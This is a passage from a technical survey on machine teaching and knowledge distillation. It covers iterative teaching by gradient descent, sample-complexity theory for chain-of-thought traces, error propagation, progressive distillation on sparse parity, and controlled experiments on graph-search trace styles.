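Fine-tuning changes the student a little at a time, so the effect of an example depends on what the student is like when it sees it. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied a teacher that picks a new example at every step. The student learns by gradient descent. At each step, it computes the gradient *g* of its loss on the example and moves its parameters *w* by −η*g*, where η is the learning rate. If the target parameters are $w^*$, the step changes the squared distance to the target by

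$$\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 \;-\; 2\eta\,\langle w - w^*,\, g\rangle$$

Liu and colleagues call $\lVert g\rVert^2$ the difficulty of the example, which measures how strongly the example pushes the student, regardless of direction. They call the inner product $\langle w - w^*, g\rangle$ its usefulness, which is high when the push is toward the target. The teacher picks the example that minimizes the whole expression.

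The simplest case has one parameter. The student predicts *y* = *wx*, and every example has the correct label, $w^*x$. With a squared-error loss, one step multiplies the student's error, $w - w^*$, by 1 − η*x*². If η is 0.1, an example with *x* = 1 removes 10% of the error, and one with *x* = 3 removes 90%. An example with *x* = 5 multiplies the error by −1.5, so the student overshoots the target and ends up further away, even though the label was correct. Reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes 66 examples with *x* = 1 but only three with *x* = 3.

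Liu and colleagues prove that, if the teacher has a rich enough supply of examples, the number it needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining error. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires the same number of additional examples. Their formula also leads the teacher to start with easy examples and move to harder ones, because the difficulty term dominates early in training, when gradients tend to be large. They observed this order when teaching a classifier to tell handwritten digits apart. On synthetic data, a student that saw the same selected examples in random order learned more slowly, so the order itself helped.

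Picking the best example at each step does not always give the best sequence. Liu and colleagues can guarantee that their teacher is never slower than random examples only if, of any two students, the one closer to the target is still at least as close after each has received its own best example. Comparing whole sequences would avoid the problem, but with *n* examples and *T* steps there are $n^T$ of them. The proofs also require a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, and the loss of a deep network is not convex. When they moved to neural networks for image recognition, Liu and colleagues taught only the final layer.

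### When the teacher misjudges the student

These teachers know exactly how the student learns. In the one-parameter case, a teacher that assumes η is 0.1 can choose *x*² = 10, which removes the whole error in one step if the assumption is right. If η is really 0.05, the same example only halves the error. If η is 0.3, it multiplies the error by −2, and repeating the lesson moves the student further from the target each time. A wrong assumption does less harm with the ridge regression student. A teacher that assumes λ = 1 gives the label 2 to teach a slope of 1, and if λ is really 2, the student learns a slope of 2/3.

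Some of a teacher's mistakes about the learner matter much more than others. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that keeps a score for each hypothesis and picks one with probability proportional to its score. Whenever an example contradicts a hypothesis, the learner multiplies that hypothesis's score by 1 − η. If the teacher's estimates of the starting scores are all within 20% of the truth, a lesson designed to leave an error rate of 2% will leave at most 3%. But Devidze and colleagues show that, however small the error in the teacher's estimate of η, there are problems where the learner ends up with an error rate of at least one half.

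In their experiments, the main cause was the teacher misjudging when to stop. Suppose the learner has one right and one wrong hypothesis with equal scores, and the teacher believes that each example contradicting a hypothesis removes 90% of its score. After one example, the teacher expects the learner to pick the wrong hypothesis only 9% of the time. If a contradiction really removes 10%, the learner picks it 47% of the time, and it takes 22 examples to reach 9%. Devidze and colleagues suggest testing the learner during the lesson and continuing until it passes.

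*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a teacher can do no better than show random examples if it does not know which concepts the learner considers and does not interact with it. If the teacher can interact with the learner, it can efficiently find a set of examples close to the optimal one.

Testing works well for simple students. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher and student use different features to describe the same objects, and the teacher cannot see the student's parameters. The teacher tests the student, builds a "virtual learner" that would give the same answers, and chooses examples to suit the virtual learner. If the student is linear and reports its numerical output, the teacher can reconstruct it exactly with as many questions as the teacher has features. If the student gives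 only yes-or-no answers, the teacher can reconstruct it approximately.

Knowing the student helps a teacher only when different students need different lessons. In *Know Thy Student* (Wang, Wu and Goodman, 2022), a teacher asked a ridge regression student five questions to estimate its λ. Teaching with that estimate removed nearly all of the student's error, while a teacher that guessed λ at random could do arbitrarily badly. For students that used support vector machines, a standard classification method, the diagnosis made no difference. They did just as well with a teacher that guessed, or with no teacher, because the classes were easy to separate.

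### Learners that make mistakes when checking examples

A student can also misread a perfectly chosen example. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) extends the theory to learners that sometimes make mistakes when they check whether an example fits a concept. In the paper, γ(*c*, *x*) is the probability that the learner misjudges whether *x* belongs to concept *c*. This probability depends on both the concept and the example. For instance, a learner is more likely to misjudge whether 8250715087503 is prime than whether it is odd or whether 27 is prime.

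Telle and colleagues define two learners. The naive learner behaves like a consistent learner, so a single error can permanently eliminate the right concept. The prudent learner chooses the concept that passes the most checks.

The smallest case has two concepts and two examples. Either example would be enough to tell the concepts apart if the learner made no mistakes. The learner errs 10% of the time on *x*₁ and 20% of the time on *x*₂, separately for each concept. The table gives the probability that the target is the only survivor or the sole leader.

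| Examples shown | Naive learner | Prudent learner |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ | 64% | 64% |
| *x*₁ | 81% | 81% |
| both | 71% | 89% |

With *x*₁ alone, the learner must judge both concepts correctly, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9. A teacher that ignores these mistakes has no reason to prefer *x*₁ to *x*₂, although the choice makes a difference of 17 points. Adding *x*₂ to *x*₁ helps the prudent learner but hurts the naive one, which gets another chance to discard the right concept. Telle and colleagues prove that extra examples never hurt the prudent learner if the probability of a mistake depends only on the example and is below one half.

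They then looked for the same effect in a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning effort set to minimal. The concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the examples were the numbers from 1 to 1,000. To measure γ, they asked the model 20 times for each pair of divisor and example whether the divisor divides the example, and counted the wrong answers.

For lessons with one example, Telle and colleagues used numbers divisible by exactly one of the five. They asked the model 100 times which of the five was a divisor, and called the share of wrong answers the teaching error. Numbers with a low average γ always had a teaching error below 10%, and often 0%. A teacher that ignored γ could pick a number with a teaching error over 50%, and in some cases 100%. A simple rule that chose examples unlikely to seem to fit the wrong concepts picked 10, 14, 11, 13 and 34 for the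 five concepts, and the model was wrong at most 2% of the time.

There was also a group of outliers, mostly multiples of 5, with a high average γ but a low teaching error. Telle and colleagues suggest that the model took a shortcut. For 835, for instance, the last digit shows that 5 is a divisor. The question implies that there is only one divisor, so the model doesn't have to check 7 or 13, which it does poorly. An average over all the checks a student might make can therefore overstate an example's difficulty, because the student may need only one.

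Teaching errors rose in lessons with two examples. The first number was a multiple of the target and at least one other candidate, and the second ruled out the remaining wrong candidates. To teach "multiples of 5", for example, the pair could be 35, a multiple that leaves 5 and 7 as candidates, and 119, a non-multiple that eliminates 7. The outliers disappeared, and the correlation between teaching error and γ was still positive but weaker. The rules for choosing examples no longer worked well. The pairs they picked had teaching errors from 39% to 100%, compared with 80% for random guessing among five options. When the target was 17, the model was wrong at least 98% of the time.

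The one-example result is a weak test, because asking which of five numbers divides 14 is nearly the same as asking about each in turn, so the two error rates were almost bound to agree. The two-example lessons are a better test because the model has to combine two facts, and its accuracy on single checks was a much weaker predictor of its performance there. Telle and colleagues chose GPT-5-nano because stronger models make almost no mistakes on these checks, but they only had it answer questions and did not train it. The experiment is evidence that a teacher should prefer steps its student can verify, but it doesn't establish how much this matters in fine-tuning.

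### What the theory predicts about a stronger teacher

The two-level formulation gives a simple prediction about teacher strength. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be all the sets of demonstrations that a weaker teacher can produce, and $\mathcal{S}$ all those that a stronger teacher can produce. Write *J*(*D*) for the student's risk after training on *D*, plus the cost of *D*. If the stronger teacher can produce everything the weaker one can, $\mathcal{W}$ is contained in $\mathcal{S}$, and

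$$\min_{D\in\mathcal{S}} J(D)\ \le\ \min_{D\in\mathcal{W}} J(D)$$

The proof is simply that the stronger teacher can always teach the weaker teacher's best lesson. Ma and colleagues make the same point about choosing a subset of the data, since a teacher that finds no better subset can give the learner all of it. Under these assumptions, a capacity gap is impossible. When researchers observe a gap that is more than noise, at least one of the assumptions must be false, and in ordinary distillation most of them are.

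The most important assumption is that the teacher chooses demonstrations to help the student. A language model solving training problems instead samples solutions in its usual style, like an expert who keeps showing 10 to the learner whose estimates lean toward zero. A correct solution that teaches the student nothing passes the developer's filter as easily as one that teaches it a lot.

The teacher also lacks the information about the student that it would need to choose well. It normally receives only the question, so its output is the same whether the student has one billion or seventy billion parameters. Dasgupta and colleagues' theorem suggests that a teacher's skill at mathematics cannot make up for this missing information, although the theorem does not apply directly because developers do know something about their students.

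The assumption that the stronger model can produce every demonstration the weaker one can holds in theory, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, but it fails in practice. If the stronger model gives a probability of 0.5 to each token in the weaker model's 200-token solution, it will write that exact solution about once in $10^{60}$ samples. An exact match isn't necessary, and a developer can ask for shorter or plainer solutions. But without such a request, a model that has learned to write long traces may almost never write a short one.

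The inequality compares only the best lesson available to each teacher, and even a teacher with full knowledge and good intentions would have to find that lesson. A stronger teacher has more lessons to search through. If its search is imperfect, as the NP-hardness results suggest it must be, it can choose a worse lesson than a weaker teacher with fewer options.

The argument concerns one student at a time, but developers often give the same demonstrations to several, as DeepSeek did with its six smaller models. Zhu and colleagues point out that a single lesson generally can't teach every student perfectly. For example, suppose the correct answer is 10 and two learners lean toward zero, one with a starting belief that carries as much weight as one example and the other with a belief that carries as much weight as three. A single example of 20 brings the first learner to 10 but the second only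 to 5. The best compromise is an example of about 26.7, which leaves each of them off by about 3.3.

The theory does not predict whether demonstrations get better or worse for a given student as teachers get stronger, if those teachers do not choose demonstrations to suit the student. Only experiments can settle that. The theory does imply that a developer with access to both a weaker and a stronger teacher need not accept a capacity gap. They can train one copy of the student on each teacher's demonstrations and keep the copy that does better on held-out problems. This requires an extra training run and enough held-out problems to show which copy is better.

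## Theory: what is gained by showing the intermediate steps

The teaching dimension counts a demonstration as one example, whether it holds a single digit or three thousand tokens of reasoning. Since 2025, several papers have worked out what the reasoning adds by comparing a student that sees only questions and final answers with one that also sees the intermediate steps. In most of this work, the problems are drawn at random from a fixed source and each has exactly one reasoning trace, so no teacher chooses either. The results therefore measure the value of seeing steps, but they don't identify which problems or steps a teacher should show.

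### One rule applied many times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model that the later papers build on. A rule takes the text so far and returns the next token. Starting from the question, the teacher applies the rule, adds the new token to the text, and repeats this *T* times. The last token is the answer and the tokens before it are the trace. The rule stays the same at every step, as a language model uses the same parameters for every token. The student has a class of possible rules that includes the teacher's. The student is tested on new problems from the same source, and only the final token counts.

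*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a class of rules for which traces make a very large difference. Each rule contains a secret string of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of that string, the rule returns the next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the secret string is 00001011, the questions are runs of zeros, and *T* is 4.

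| Question | Trace and answer | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 |
| 0000 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |

Each answer is a different bit of the secret, so knowing one doesn't help with the others. A student that sees only answers has to see all four questions, but the trace for the last question contains all four answers.

The gap widens with longer traces. Suppose *T* is 1,000, there are 1,000 such questions, and the student knows that the secret starts with 1,000 zeros. A student that sees only answers needs about 2,300 random draws to see 90% of the questions. A student that sees traces can answer every question up to the longest one it has seen, so nine random draws cover 90% on average. A teacher that chooses the questions needs only one trace, for the longest question. Without traces, even that teacher must show all 1,000 answers, because every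 pattern of answers is possible.

### How many random problems are enough

The class of secret strings has a VC dimension of 1, which makes it as simple as thresholds on a line by the usual measure. Applying a simple rule many times can therefore produce a class of questions and answers that is hard to learn.

Joshi and colleagues argue that traces help because a trace of *T* tokens contains *T* ordinary examples of the rule, so *m* traces contain *mT* examples. A class with VC dimension *d* can label *mT* points in at most about $(emT/d)^d$ ways. The number of demonstrations a student needs depends on the logarithm of this count, which gives a bound proportional to *d* log *T*. When a student is given only answers, the intermediate texts are missing from its data, and with a vocabulary of two tokens each question has up to $2^T$ possible continuations. Replacing *mT* with $m2^T$ gives a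 bound proportional to *dT*, and for some classes, such as the secret strings, no learner can avoid this growth.

Three papers in 2026 improved the bound for traces. Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on *T*, at the price of a factor that can be exponential in *d*. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then removed that factor too. For two-token vocabularies, the number of random demonstrations needed is at most of order

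$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the share of new problems on which the student may fail and δ is the probability of an unlucky training sample. This bound can't be improved in general, because it is already the best possible for learning to predict a single token. It also holds under a strict standard, which counts a problem as a failure if any token in the student's trace is wrong. A longer trace gives the student more places to go wrong, but it also contains more worked steps to learn from, and roughly speaking the two effects cancel.

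Li's learner is far too slow to use. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, later reached the same bound with a simpler method. They train several students on random resamples of the demonstrations and have them vote on every token. For traces of 3,000 tokens and a 1% chance of failure, their formula gives 20 students. Voting works because the students tend to go wrong at different steps, so the majority can be right at every step even if no single student is. Developers usually train only one student, and Li gives a class where the number of demonstrations one student needs can still grow with log *T*, even if it fits every training trace. That growth is slow, since going from 300 to 3,000 tokens multiplies log *T* by only 1.4.

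For students that see only answers, the rate of growth in *T* depends on the class, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that almost any rate between constant and linear is possible. The table omits ε, δ and constant factors from the bounds. The Littlestone dimension, *L*, is the number of mistakes an opponent who picks the questions can force on the best learner.

| Class of rules | Final answers only | Whole traces |
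|---|---|---|
| VC dimension *d* | From constant to *dT*, depending on the class | *d* |
| *N* rules in total | At most log *N* | At most log *N* |
| Littlestone dimension *L* | At most *L* log *T* | At most *L* |
| Linear thresholds on the last *d* bits | At most *d*² | *d* |

The guarantee in the row for *N* rules does not depend on *T* because *N* rules produce at most *N* different ways of answering, however often the teacher applies them. It applies to every real student, since a network has finitely many settings, but it is as weak as the halving bound, which also grows with log *N*.

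In the last row, the rule gives a weight to each of the last *d* bits and outputs 1 if the weighted sum reaches a cut-off. Here traces help mainly by reducing computation. Every token in a trace gives the student one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard linear programming finds suitable weights quickly. Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can learn the same class from final answers alone, provided that a certain family of small circuits is hard to learn. That assumption follows from common cryptographic ones, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. They consider this difference in computation perhaps the biggest advantage of training on traces. The teaching dimension doesn't capture it, because it ignores how much computation the learner has to do.

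The saving in examples depends on the problems being drawn at random. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead counts the mistakes of a learner that answers questions one at a time, in the worst possible order. For linear thresholds, the lowest achievable number of mistakes is of order *d*² for any trace length, whether or not the learner sees the trace after each question.

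Three other assumptions matter for distillation. All steps must follow the same rule, because the number of demonstrations would again grow in proportion to *T* if each step followed a different one. The traces must contain no mistakes, and the student must be able to represent the teacher's rule exactly, which a small network may not be able to do.

The bounds also allow some errors, whereas a teaching set must identify the concept exactly. In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), a model trained on logic problems, with traces that derived new facts one step at a time, reached an accuracy of 1.000 on problems of the same kind and 0.999 on problems generated in another way. This is an excellent result by the standard of Joshi and colleagues, but the model still hasn't learned the rule exactly.

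### Chain-of-thought information

The bounds so far are for the worst class and the worst source of problems, and they treat all traces as equally good. A finer measure comes from Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*. Let $h_*$ be the right hypothesis, meaning the teacher's way of producing traces and answers. The chain-of-thought information at error level ε is

$$\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)=\min_{h\,:\,\mathrm{err}(h)>\varepsilon}\;-\ln \Pr_x\big[h \text{ and } h_* \text{ give the same trace and answer to } x\big]$$

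The minimum is taken over all hypotheses whose final answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of problems. The information is high if every such hypothesis would usually produce a visibly different trace.

A short proof turns this into a number of demonstrations. A bad hypothesis matches the teacher on one random problem with probability at most $e^{-\mathcal{I}}$, so it matches on *m* problems with probability at most $e^{-m\mathcal{I}}$. If the class has |*H*| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives is at most $|H|e^{-m\mathcal{I}}$. This falls to δ when

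$$m=\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)}$$

With final answers alone, the denominator would be about ε. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With fewer than $\ln(1/\delta)/\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, the probability that some bad hypothesis fits all of them is at least δ.

They illustrate traces with the question of whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger, which some older language models got wrong. Suppose the student is considering two rules, the correct one for comparing decimals and a wrong one that treats the digits after the point as a whole number. Under the wrong rule, 8.10 is larger because 10 is more than 9. Suppose also that the rules give different answers to 5% of problems, and that 40% of problems involve numbers with different numbers of decimal places. (These percentages are invented.) The table compares four things the teacher could write.

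| Teacher's text | Problems where the wrong rule's text would differ | Information | Problems needed for a 95% chance of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8.9" | 5% | 0.05 | 59 |
| "I'll compare these carefully. 8.9" | 5% | 0.05 | 59 |
| "8.90 and 8.10. 90 is more than 10. 8.9" | 40% | 0.51 | 6 |
| "Add zeros until both have equally many decimals, then compare. 8.9" | 100% | Infinite | 1 |

The remark about comparing carefully adds tokens but no information, because a student following the wrong rule could write it too. Writing out the padded numbers shows which rule the student used, even when both rules give the same answer. Given 8.4 and 7.35, for example, both rules pick 8.4, but only a student following the right rule would first rewrite it as 8.40.

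The last row shows a weakness of the measure, which assumes a learner that checks every hypothesis against the text. That learner identifies the rule as soon as a trace states it. A network trained in small steps can learn to repeat the sentence about adding zeros and still answer 8.10. The measure therefore captures how much an ideal learner could learn from a trace, which is an upper limit on the trace's value to a real learner.

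If the student's class includes the teacher's way of writing traces, the information is always at least ε, so seeing traces never hurts an ideal learner. Without that assumption, traces can do harm. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that contains a hypothesis with perfect final answers but none that reproduces the teacher's trace on any problem. A student that looks for the hypothesis with the fewest mismatches can't identify the one with the right answers, because every hypothesis has a mismatch on every problem. The student could learn normally if it ignored the traces.

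This resembles the case of a small model that could learn the answers but can't imitate a large model's reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because a trace in the example is entirely wrong if it differs anywhere, while the fine-tuning loss is computed for each token, so a student that can't match the whole trace may still learn from parts of it.

### How one wrong step spreads

Even a student that has learned most of the steps has to use its own results when it works alone. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate what the student gains by working in steps from what it loses. In their model, a fixed procedure breaks a problem into smaller questions, and each question can depend on earlier answers. To compute 7 × 26, the student answers four:

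1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

With intermediate steps, the student needs only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition, so it can solve 7 × 26 without having trained on a product of this size.

Now suppose the student makes one mistake, 7 × 2 = 15. The second answer becomes 150 and the last becomes 192. The student does the final addition correctly, but with a wrong input. An error of 1 in the first step becomes an error of 10 in the answer, while the same error in the third step would change the answer by only 1.

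Zhang and colleagues prove that the student's expected error is at most the sum of two parts, which they call the oracle-trajectory risk and the trajectory-mismatch risk. The first is the error the student would make on the last question if all the earlier steps were right. The second is the change in its last answer caused by its own earlier mistakes. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 10.

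How fast the second part grows depends on two numbers. The first, φ, limits how much the student's answer can change when a question changes slightly. The second, δ, does the same for the procedure that turns earlier results into new questions. (This δ has nothing to do with the probability of an unlucky sample.) If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, a small discrepancy at each step can grow over *K* steps by a factor of up to

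$$1+\phi\delta+(\phi\delta)^2+\dots+(\phi\delta)^{K-2}$$

With 21 steps, this factor is about 2 when φδ is 0.5, exactly 20 when φδ is 1, and about 6,650 when φδ is 1.5. If φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, errors can grow exponentially even when φδ is below 1, because the procedure can amplify differences between questions without using the student's answers. Zhang and colleagues give examples that reach their bounds exactly, so no better general guarantee is possible.

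They also show that some limit on sensitivity is essential. If a tiny change can make the student's answers, the procedure or the grading jump, a student that is almost exactly right on every individual question can still end with the largest possible error. Right-or-wrong grading of a numerical answer has such a jump, since 181.999 gets no more credit than 12 when the correct answer is 182.

A simpler calculation shows when working in steps stops helping. Suppose a student gets 70% of problems right by answering directly, and gets each step of a trace right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and it never recovers from one, it reaches the right answer 82% of the time with a 20-step trace, but only 61% with a 50-step trace. Beyond about 35 steps, it does better by answering directly. A student that checks its work can do better, and a procedure that includes such checks could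 have a smaller δ in Zhang and colleagues' terms.

This growth in errors is consistent with Li's bound, which doesn't depend on trace length, because the two results hold different things fixed. Li's student trains on enough complete traces to keep its failure rate on whole traces below ε, so it must make fewer mistakes per step when traces are longer. Zhang and colleagues take a student with a given error on individual questions and study what happens as the number of steps grows. After a mistake, that student may face questions that never occur in a correct trace. Cobbe and colleagues observed an example of this problem, in which solutions that go off course quickly become unrecoverable.

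Zhang and colleagues assume that the student already has the right procedure for breaking up the problem. In distillation, the student has to learn that procedure from the same traces that teach it the individual answers, so it can also fail by asking the wrong subquestion.

### Sparse parity: a case where a half-trained teacher helps

Traces can expose what lies behind an answer, and so can answers from a teacher that hasn't finished learning. In *progressive distillation*, the student trains first on the outputs of checkpoints, which are versions of the teacher saved during its training, and then on the outputs of the final teacher. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* that this can reduce the number of examples a student needs to learn a problem called sparse parity.

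Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the product of the numbers at *k* fixed positions, which the student doesn't know. With *d* = 100 and *k* = 6, there are about 1.2 billion possible choices of positions. An ideal learner needs few examples, because each wrong choice gives the wrong label half the time. After 40 random examples, the chance that at least one wrong choice still fits them all is about 0.1%. But a network trained by gradient descent has to find the right positions by gradual adjustment, and the known lower bound for this kind of learning is of order $d^{k-1}$ examples, or 10 billion before constant factors.

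The task is difficult because the correct labels contain no hint about any single input. The table shows the case where the label is the product of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It compares a fully trained teacher with a simplified half-trained one that has found the two relevant inputs but averages them instead of multiplying them.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Fully trained teacher | Half-trained teacher |
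|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The fully trained teacher's output averages 0 whether $x_1$ is +1 or −1, so these averages don't distinguish $x_1$ from an input that has no effect. In the general problem, the same is true of any group of fewer than *k* inputs, so a student can't find the relevant inputs one at a time.

The half-trained teacher's output averages 0.5 when $x_1$ is +1 and −0.5 when it is −1, while an irrelevant input makes no difference to the average. The outputs therefore immediately show which inputs matter, even though the teacher is useless as a source of answers because it is right in the first row, wrong in the last and gives no answer in the other two.

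Panigrahi and colleagues prove that a real network passes through a similar state. Early in training, the gradient is slightly larger for the weights on relevant inputs than for the others. After one large step, the weights on relevant inputs have a size of about 1/(2*k*), and the rest are about *d* times smaller. The network's output then has a positive correlation of order 1/*k* with each relevant input. These correlations disappear later, when the network learns to combine the relevant inputs into a product. The teacher needs on the order of $d^{k-1}$ examples to detect the small difference in gradients, but its checkpoint lets the student skip that search.

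### The two sample requirements

Suppose the final teacher's loss is of order $d^{-c}$, where *c* is at least 1 and a larger *c* means a more accurate teacher. Ignoring constant factors, a student of width *w* that trains first on the half-trained checkpoint and then on the final teacher reaches a loss of ε with

$$k^2\log(dw/\delta)\;+\;2^k d^2k^4\varepsilon^{-2}\log(k/\delta)$$

examples, where δ is again the probability of failure. A student that trains only on the final teacher needs at least

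$$d^{\min(2c,\;k-1)}$$

In the first formula, finding the relevant inputs accounts for only the first term, which grows with the logarithm of *d*. The second term comes from learning to combine those inputs.

In the second formula, the minimum number of examples rises as the teacher gets more accurate, until it reaches the $d^{k-1}$ needed to learn from the correct labels. A teacher that still makes small errors can leave faint traces of the relevant inputs in its outputs, but a student needs many examples to distinguish them from noise, and the traces get fainter as the teacher's accuracy improves. If *c* is only 1, the minimum is of order *d*² and the theorem no longer establishes an advantage for progressive distillation.

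The theorem compares how fast the number of examples grows and doesn't predict the number itself. For *k* = 6 and a sufficiently accurate final teacher, doubling *d* multiplies the requirement for progressive distillation by about 4 and the minimum for ordinary distillation by 32. At *d* = 100 and ε = 0.1, however, the formula gives more than 80 billion for progressive distillation and 10 billion for ordinary distillation. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the theorem can't establish which method needs fewer examples at that size.

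Panigrahi and colleagues did find a large advantage in an experiment at that size. They trained a teacher with 50,000 hidden units on the problem with *d* = 100 and *k* = 6. Its accuracy stayed near chance for millions of steps and then rose sharply. They took checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of this rise, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Each student had 100 hidden units and trained on one of these checkpoints for a million steps, then on the final teacher. Only the student that started with the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy. A less accurate teacher therefore isn't helpful in itself, since the student that started with the earliest and least accurate checkpoint didn't reach 100%.

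The proof needs much more specific conditions than the experiment:

- The inputs are independent and uniformly random, and both networks have one hidden layer.
- The student has roughly $2^k k$ hidden units, ignoring logarithmic factors.
- Training has two separate stages. The first adjusts only the hidden layer, using a large batch of examples so that the gradient has little noise, and the second adjusts only the output weights.
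- Training uses the hinge loss, which penalizes an output that has the wrong sign or is too close to zero.
- The student sees the teacher's numerical outputs and switches from the checkpoint to the final teacher between the two stages.

The experiment used one example per step, and its student was narrower than the proof requires. The teacher's outputs were also almost all-or-nothing, so the advantage didn't depend on finely graded probabilities. Panigrahi and colleagues found similar benefits when training language models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and books, although they have no proof for that case.

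The result proves that a more accurate teacher is not always better, but it doesn't contradict the inequality for teachers that choose their lessons. A fully trained teacher could reveal the relevant inputs by writing a trace that multiplies them one at a time, but in the theorem it can only report its answer. The weaker teacher is also an earlier version of the stronger one, and the student still needs the stronger one to finish learning. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether the same effect occurs when a student trains on text its teacher has written, where one question can have many solutions.

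## Controlled experiments on tasks with a known solution method

Theorems about idealized learners don't show how a real neural network responds to the form of a reasoning trace. To study this, researchers use tasks that an ordinary program can solve, such as finding the path with the lowest total weight through a graph. The program writes down its steps as it works, so every trace is correct. By changing the program, researchers can change the order or number of steps while keeping the problems the same. Comparisons between traces from language models are less clean, because longer traces usually also differ in wording, level of detail and number of failed steps.

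### Two ways to search a small graph

*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the path with the lowest total weight through a layered graph. Such a graph has layers of nodes between a start and a finish, and each link has a weight and leads from one layer to the next.

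In a small example, the start S leads to A (weight 3) and B (weight 1). A leads to C (1) and D (2), and B leads to C (1) and D (3). C and D lead to the finish T, with weights 2 and 1. The path with the lowest total weight is S → B → C → T, with a total of 4.

A trace lists partial paths with their total weights. Each step adds one node to a path already in the trace. Once the program has found a lower-weight path to a node, it no longer extends the higher-weight one. The table shows a trace from each of two methods.

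| Step | Layer by layer | Depth first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S A 3 | S A 3 |
| 2 | S B 1 | S A C 4 |
| 3 | S A C 4 | S A C T 6 |
| 4 | S B D 4 | S A D 5 |
| 5 | S A D 5 | S A D T 6 |
| 6 | S B C 2 | S B 1 |
| 7 | S B C T 4 | S B C 2 |
| 8 | S B D T 5 | S B C T 4 |
| 9 | | S B D 4 |
| 10 | | S B D T 5 |

The layer-by-layer method finds the lowest cost of reaching every node in a layer before it moves on, so it uses each of the eight links once. This is the standard efficient solution, known as dynamic programming. The depth-first method follows one path to the finish before it goes back for another. Here it extended C and D to the finish before it tried B, which gives a lower-cost route to both, so it had to repeat those two extensions. If it had started with B, it would also have needed only eight steps.

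The graphs in the experiment had up to seven layers after the start, each with up to six nodes. Layer-by-layer traces averaged 33 steps and depth-first traces averaged 58, about 75% more. A third program picked the next link at random from all available links, and its traces averaged 43 steps.

### The longer traces taught better

Each student had 28.5 million parameters and started from random values, so no earlier training could favor one style. Alberghi and colleagues trained every student on the same number of tokens, either 32 million or 128 million. Since depth-first traces are longer, the depth-first student saw about a third fewer graphs. It still found the lowest-cost path through new graphs most often, followed by the layer-by-layer student and then the random-order student. The gap between the depth-first and layer-by-layer students was even larger when both trained on about 200,000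 graphs.

The depth-first traces varied more in length, and the student had to learn more different additions to compute the costs. Despite these disadvantages, the student trained on them learned sooner to extend only the cheapest known path to each node, which the layer-by-layer student never fully learned to do. Progress was often sudden. Around the start of the second pass through the data, the share of the depth-first student's steps that built on the cheapest known paths jumped from 50% to 98%, and the share with costs that matched their paths jumped from 33% to 97%. The sparse parity theorem also has a teacher that is worse by the usual standard but more useful to the student, although in that case the more useful teacher gives wrong answers.

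Length alone does not explain the result. Alberghi and colleagues also tested layer-by-layer traces with every step written twice in a row, which made them longer than the depth-first traces, at 65 steps on average. When trained on the same number of tokens, the student did slightly worse with these traces than with the plain version. This may be because it saw about half as many graphs, but the padding did not provide the benefit of depth-first traces.

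In another version, the program ignored each completed step with probability one half and had to redo the ignored steps later. The student trained on these traces found the cheapest path only 18% of the time. It kept getting stuck in loops, so its own traces averaged 231 steps, compared with 65 in the traces it had learned from.

The 18% comes from greedy decoding. When the student sampled its tokens instead, it found the optimal path 81% of the time, with traces of 74 steps. Sampling also improved the student trained on randomly ordered steps, from 82% to as much as 87%, so greedy decoding had understated what both students learned. If the program that writes the training traces chooses at random among several next steps, a student that always picks the most likely one will write traces unlike any it has seen.

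### Does confidence explain the result?

Alberghi and colleagues explain their results with next-token confidence, the average probability that a trained student gives to the tokens it writes. The depth-first student had the highest confidence and the random-order student the lowest. A depth-first step usually continues the path in the step just before it, so the student can easily predict what comes next. They suggest that this predictability makes depth-first traces easier to learn from.

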